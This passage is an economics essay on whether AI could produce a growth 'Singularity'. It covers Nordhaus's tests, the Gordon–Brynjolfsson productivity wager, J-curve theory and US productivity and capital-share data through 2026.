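The 2018 paper does show that runaway growth was far outside the range Gordon considered. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern, had predicted that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years and calculated that this would require productivity to grow 6 percent a year, a rate he called astounding. In the 2016 debate, which Northwestern University published, he named AI as the field making the most progress but predicted "a continuation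 of what's already happened". Two years later he still expected AI to replace jobs gradually. He cited, among other evidence, a poll in which corporate leaders said that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised revenue or cut costs by less than 1 percent.

Gordon also cites a finding that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years has risen 15-fold since the 1970s. He doesn't connect this to Nordhaus's model, which assumes that information capital improves at a constant rate and doesn't include researchers. But if each doubling takes more research than the last, improvement will slow unless research keeps expanding. Singularity theorists expect AI to do that research, and past data on human researchers can't show whether it will.

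### Did the tests ask the wrong question?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, discussed the study in a 2015 blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He pointed out that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. He also noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. He had no complaint about the method and thought Nordhaus had set "a good standard for future efforts." He asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better.

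Hanson read the failed tests as evidence against one mechanism, but not against others. *Data-Driven Automation* later described another mechanism that is compatible with low estimates of the elasticity, though this compatibility is not evidence that the economy works that way.

Readers interested in AI raised a more basic objection. In a forum thread on Nordhaus's paper, one commenter argued that the effect of self-improving AI would be "almost by definition invisible in present data", because the economy would look normal until the machines crossed some threshold. Another doubted that trends outside AI would be informative. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asked whether the study was a good test of predictions about when advanced AI will arrive. It is a poor test because Nordhaus measured how far computers had already replaced other inputs, and those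 data can't include the effects of AI that hasn't been built yet.

Some readers have treated the study as a forecast. Google DeepMind researchers report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that Nordhaus places rapid acceleration at least 100 years away. He did give that figure, but he got it by extrapolating two trends. The researchers also cite a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave even odds that AI would speed up growth about tenfold by the end of this century. Unlike Nordhaus, Erdil and Besiroglu were judging how future AI might change the trends he extrapolated.

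### Would the tests warn in time?

Nordhaus had an answer to the forum objection. He based his conclusion on trends to date and suggested that anyone worried about a Singularity repeat the tests to see whether the trends were changing. He expected "sufficient warning signals" before nearly all income went to capital, giving people time to think about how to organize such a society.

Nordhaus is right within his own model. The table uses the settings of his simulation, in which capital improves 10 percent a year. It leaves out depreciation and starts with capital and output growing at the same rate.

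| Capital's share of income | Output growth (% a year) | Years until growth passes 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 6.7 | 42 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 30 |
| 60% | 11.4 | 18 |
| 70% | 15.6 | 8 |

An economist who checked capital's share every few years would notice the rise decades ahead. The first row also shows that the United States wasn't on this path in 2015, when capital's share was about 40 percent and output was growing less than half as fast as in the model. Most American capital is buildings and ordinary equipment, which improve slowly.

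The long warning depends on capital improving at a steady rate, which the forum commenter doubts. Information capital was about 10 percent of the US capital stock in 2012. If it earned a proportionate share of capital income, it received about 4 percent of national income. If AI began to improve itself and doubled the quality of all information capital in one year, output would therefore rise by about 3 percent, which would be remarkable but nowhere near a Singularity. Nordhaus's point that improving an input matters only in proportion to that input's economic weight is thus a good reply to anyone who expects faster computing alone to transform growth.

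This reply is weaker if AI also learns to do work that only people could do before. Capital's share could then jump within a few years, with no sign of the jump in its earlier values.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticizes Nordhaus for not distinguishing growth that speeds up forever from growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. In a simple model of the second kind, the growth rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. Growth might be 5 percent with 20 years left, 10 percent with 10 years left and 20 percent with 5 years left. Anyone who waited for a second or third doubling to be sure of the trend would have used up most of the 20 years.

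In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, an AI research group, Philip Trammell, the economist who surveyed growth models with Anton Korinek, called Nordhaus's method a great insight. But he worried that it could be "a really lagging indicator", like a weather forecaster who looks out of the window to see whether it's raining. (He also mistakenly recalled all of Nordhaus's indicators as flat, when two were positive.) He thought the delay would be severe mainly if AI first improved itself as software and affected the rest of the economy later. If automation spread through industry from the start, the indicators could move well in advance.

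Trammell proposes watching particular products as well as the whole economy. For each product, he calculates how much of the price ends up with owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain:

capital's full share = capital's direct share + the sum over all inputs of (input's share of the price × that input's own full share)

Of the price of a $5 cup of coffee, $1 might go to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' revenue eventually reaches owners of capital, capital's full share of the price is ($1 + $1.50) / $5, or 50 percent. Economists can solve for this share in every industry at once using official tables of what industries buy from each other.

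A full share of 100 percent would mean the product needed no human labor at any stage. If computer chips approached that level before other goods, economists would have an earlier warning than national totals can give, because further AI runs on chips. Trammell found that the full share for chips had stayed at about 50 percent. But the US government publishes tables detailed enough to separate out chips only once every five years, so this indicator could also miss a fast change.

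## What the data since 2020 say about the disagreement

Output per hour in US nonfarm business has grown about 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Gordon expected no such pickup, but the pickup doesn't by itself explain why growth was slow before. It should last if growth was slow only because digital technology takes time to raise productivity, but it must have some temporary cause if the gains from the great inventions had been used up.

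### Four explanations for the slow years

In the 2017 draft of their paper on the productivity paradox, Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighed four explanations for why productivity grew slowly while AI improved quickly. The first, false hopes, is that the technology will never do as much for the economy as its admirers expect, which is closest to Gordon's view. The second is mismeasurement, where the gains exist but don't show up in the statistics. The third is redistribution. For example, a trading firm that spends millions to place orders a millisecond before its rivals may profit, but mostly at their expense, so total output hardly rises. The fourth is that the gains lag behind the technology because companies need years to reorganize around it.

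They judged lags to be the most important explanation. Only lags imply that measured growth will later speed up on its own. They also pointed out that productivity growth in one decade has been a poor guide to growth in the next. That weakens Gordon's forecast, which started from the average since 1972, though it gives no reason to expect fast growth either.

### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve arises because statisticians don't count what companies invest in reorganizing, so measured productivity growth is first too low and later too high. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make 10 units a year. It then assigns 10 of them to spend a year redesigning the work around AI, while the other 90 make 900 units. Statisticians count 100 employees and 900 units, so measured productivity falls from 10 units per employee to 9. If the redesign is worth as much as the 100 units those 10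 employees would have made, true productivity hasn't changed.

The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods let each make 11.5 units. Measured productivity jumps 28 percent, from 9 to 11.5, although the true gain is 15 percent. Statisticians also attribute the whole gain to TFP, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment, as it would be if the company had bought a machine.

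Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, developed the theory with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. He explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. The three economists found that for earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10 percent of productivity.

The theory is plausible but hard to test, because it can explain both slow growth, when companies are still investing, and fast growth, when the investment is paying off. Syverson accepts that even persistently slow growth wouldn't show that AI was having no effect. The theory does have one testable implication, which is that measured TFP should grow unusually fast once the payoff begins.

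### The $400 wager

Gordon and Brynjolfsson bet $400 on a simpler question, whether productivity growth in US private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Brynjolfsson wins if it does. The threshold is above the 1.5 percent average of 2007–2019 and below the 2.1 percent average since 1947.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, put growth at 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 through the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the Bureau's preliminary figure, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The Bureau also appears to have raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, the previous value listed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%,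 Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The average over 27 quarters is then:

(26 × 2.1 + 0.7 + 3.6) / 27 ≈ 2.2 percent a year

The 0.7 is the second-quarter revision. To average 1.8 percent over all 40 quarters, the quarterly rates must add up to 72. They already add up to about 59, so the remaining 13 quarters need to average:

(72 − 59) / 13 = 1.0 percent a year

Brynjolfsson is therefore well ahead. Gordon's 2016 book forecast growth of 1.2 percent a year for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly than in nonfarm business. Gordon would still lose the bet if growth now fell to the rate he predicted.

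Gordon could win if growth fell further. Between 2010 and 2013, a period about as long as the wager has left, output per hour grew only 0.75 percent a year. Fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. Data revisions could also affect the result. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

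The wager can't settle the argument about causes. Brynjolfsson would win even if AI had nothing to do with the result.

### Has the harvest begun?

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has contributed to the recent productivity growth. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI. McAfee praised the article in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), but conceded that he should have said "probably here". He added that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory in the wager.

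The official estimate of productivity growth in 2025 is lower, at 2.1 percent for nonfarm business as of August. Brynjolfsson wrote before the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published its fourth-quarter data, which were weak. In the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, productivity growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025. It should have sped up if the harvest phase had begun in 2025.

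Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers another explanation in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. As they let that surplus shrink, output per hour rose without any new technology. Labor productivity growth went from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent after 2022, but output grew no faster than before, and firms added far fewer hours of work. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to 5 percent.

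Luck tested this across industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 later had the largest slowdowns in hours. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back on labor or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. One of the six was based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

This is good evidence that surplus labor mattered in the first years of the pickup. The evidence is weaker for 2025 and 2026, because the detailed industry data on productivity end in 2024. To add 1.1 points a year to productivity growth for three years by shedding surplus labor, firms would have needed a surplus of about 3 percent at the start. They can shed it only once, so it can explain less of the fast growth the longer that growth lasts.

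Firms may also be adding few hours because workers are scarce. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the slow growth in hours to a labor force that is hardly growing, and the article describes layoffs as low. Hours in nonfarm business rose 0.4 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau's figures, although Luck writes that hours are falling.

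Syverson is more open to a role for AI. He puts productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, but notes that the pickup began when AI investment was still small. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses at the time. Productivity has picked up more in industries that use AI more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity rose a lot with little use of AI, though Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically risky. The J-curve complicates the test further, since heavy users of AI should look less productive at first.

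Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. This weakens the claim that AI's productivity gains have arrived. It weakens Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2014 argument less, because that argument was about digital technology in general. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about the delay if older software and online services finally raised productivity after 2020, but not if the cause was surplus labor or a livelier job market.

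### Why TFP tells a different story

Luck's most striking number is TFP growth of 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, when labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. The TFP figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a similar figure of 0.2 percent, though he describes it as labor productivity.

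The two measures can diverge because extra equipment per worker raises labor productivity but not TFP. Suppose companies build data centers and capital per hour grows 5 percent. If capital earns 40 percent of income, labor productivity rises 2 percent even if TFP doesn't grow. Capital per hour can also rise when hours worked stop growing. Luck finds that total capital grew more slowly after 2022 than in 2013–2019, so weak growth in hours probably mattered more than data centers over the post-2022 period as a whole. The San Francisco series also excludes gains from longer shifts or greater effort, which would raise labor productivity temporarily.

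Investment booms can widen the gap, because statisticians count a new data center as capital once it is running, even if its customers take years to use it well.

Small errors or revisions could change the 0.07 percent figure a lot, because one year of TFP growth is a small remainder after several large subtractions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts business-sector labor productivity growth over those four quarters at 3.0 percent, half a percentage point above Luck's figure, so TFP growth was probably higher as well. Syverson reports that TFP shows the same pickup as labor productivity over the longer period since 2022, though he doesn't say whether he removed the effect of people and machines working harder.

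Even so, weak TFP growth is awkward for Brynjolfsson. The J-curve predicts it in the early phase, but measured TFP should grow unusually fast in the harvest phase. The data fit an economy still investing in AI better than one already collecting the returns, though they would also fit an AI boom that eventually disappoints.

### The Stanford tracker

Even a lasting revival in productivity wouldn't show that information capital is replacing labor widely enough for growth to keep accelerating. Nordhaus wanted economists to repeat his six tests for this, and Brynjolfsson's own research center, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now repeats three of them. *The Transformation Tracker* follows 12 indicators, including the three from Nordhaus: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The Lab leaves out the capital-output ratio. It also leaves out the elasticity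 of substitution, because economists can't estimate it reliably and promptly, and productivity missing from the official accounts, because nobody publishes it regularly.

The additions include real interest rates. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and will demand a higher return. Rates could therefore rise before growth does, so tracking them could partly address the complaint that economic data lag behind AI. The Lab also tracks electricity and the measure Trammell proposed, capital's share of a product's price through the whole supply chain.

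For each indicator, the Lab fits a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how the indicator might have moved after 2019 if it had merely fluctuated around its 2010 level. A current value in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20 percent counts as contradictory evidence, and any other value is neutral.

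| Indicator | Stanford, July 2026 | Nordhaus's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output growth | Neutral | Not a separate test |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Negative |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | Not a separate test |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Not tested |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Positive |
| Capital's full share, electronics | Neutral | Not tested |
| Capital's full share, highest industry | Neutral | Not tested |
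| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Positive, as part of information capital |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Not a separate test |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Positive, as part of information capital |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Not tested |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Not tested |

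The Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. The ratings in an earlier version, *The Takeoff Tracker*, were the same except for the interest rate, which was rated neutral.

Six of the 12 indicators are above neutral, whereas chance alone would put two or three there if nothing had changed since 2010. But the baseline makes it easy for any series that was already rising to get a high rating. An indicator that stood at 40 percent in 2010 and kept gaining 0.3 points a year, as it long had, would be near 45 percent by 2026. It would still be on its old trend, but the Lab would compare it with simulations centered on 40. The Lab does this on purpose, because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. Its notes on both "strong" indicators describe an old upward trend continuing, so neither rating shows that AI has made the indicator rise faster.

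The pattern is much the same as the one Nordhaus found. Capital's share and information capital point toward a Singularity, and productivity growth doesn't.

### Capital's share and the AI investment boom

Capital's share has risen sharply since the middle of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its series began in 1947. That leaves about 47 percent for capital. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of national income. The other 50.4 percent in the third quarter is not all income from capital, because it includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed.

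The timing of the fall in labor's share suggests a cause other than automation. Judging by the Bureau's indexes of labor costs and prices, labor's share of business output was about the same in mid-2025 as in early 2024, then fell by about 1.8 percentage points in a year. About 70 percent of that fall came in the first two quarters of 2026, when business prices rose at annual rates of 4.7 and 7.4 percent while hourly pay rose at only 2.0 and 2.4 percent. Productivity grew slowly in both quarters. Labor's share therefore fell in early 2026 mainly because prices rose faster than pay, whereas in Nordhaus's model it falls because more and better capital raises output.

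The episode also shows that straight-line forecasts of the Singularity are unreliable. If capital's share kept rising 1.8 percentage points a year from 47 percent, it would reach Nordhaus's 80 percent threshold around 2044, but at the 0.47 points a year he used, it would reach it around 2096.

Investment is easier to connect to AI. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centers and their equipment has climbed sharply, and that companies making AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In the Stanford data, information equipment's share of business equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s.

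That recovery reverses the decline Nordhaus found in computers' share of the capital stock after 2000. A rising share would imply an elasticity of substitution above 1 if computer prices were still falling. But Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips and other data center supplies have risen, and the Stanford measure values equipment at current prices. Some of the increase may therefore reflect higher prices rather than firms replacing labor with computers.

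There is also little sign of machines taking over production from start to finish. Capital's full share in electronics is flat or falling slightly. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole has grown only 0.5 percent a year since 2019.

### From 2 percent to 20

Gordon complained in 2014 that the optimists never named a growth rate, but some now do. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

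| Growth (% a year) | What it refers to | Years to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | US labor productivity, 2007–2019 | 47 |
| 2.2 | US labor productivity since the end of 2019 | 32 |
| 2.8 | US labor productivity, 1995–2004 | 25 |
| 4.5 | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline for total output | 16 |
| 20 | Nordhaus's threshold for total output | 4 |

Gordon and Brynjolfsson's wager depends on the difference between the first two rows. An extra percentage point or two of growth would be a major change for Americans. Syverson calculates that even an increase from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would make output per person 7 percent higher after ten years. Growth at Moll and Imas's baseline would be faster than in any period in Gordon's table and would prove him badly wrong, but it would still be less than a quarter of Nordhaus's threshold.

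A Singularity also requires the growth rate to keep rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows that labor productivity grew over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at the same rate as in 2025, which is also its average rate since 1947.
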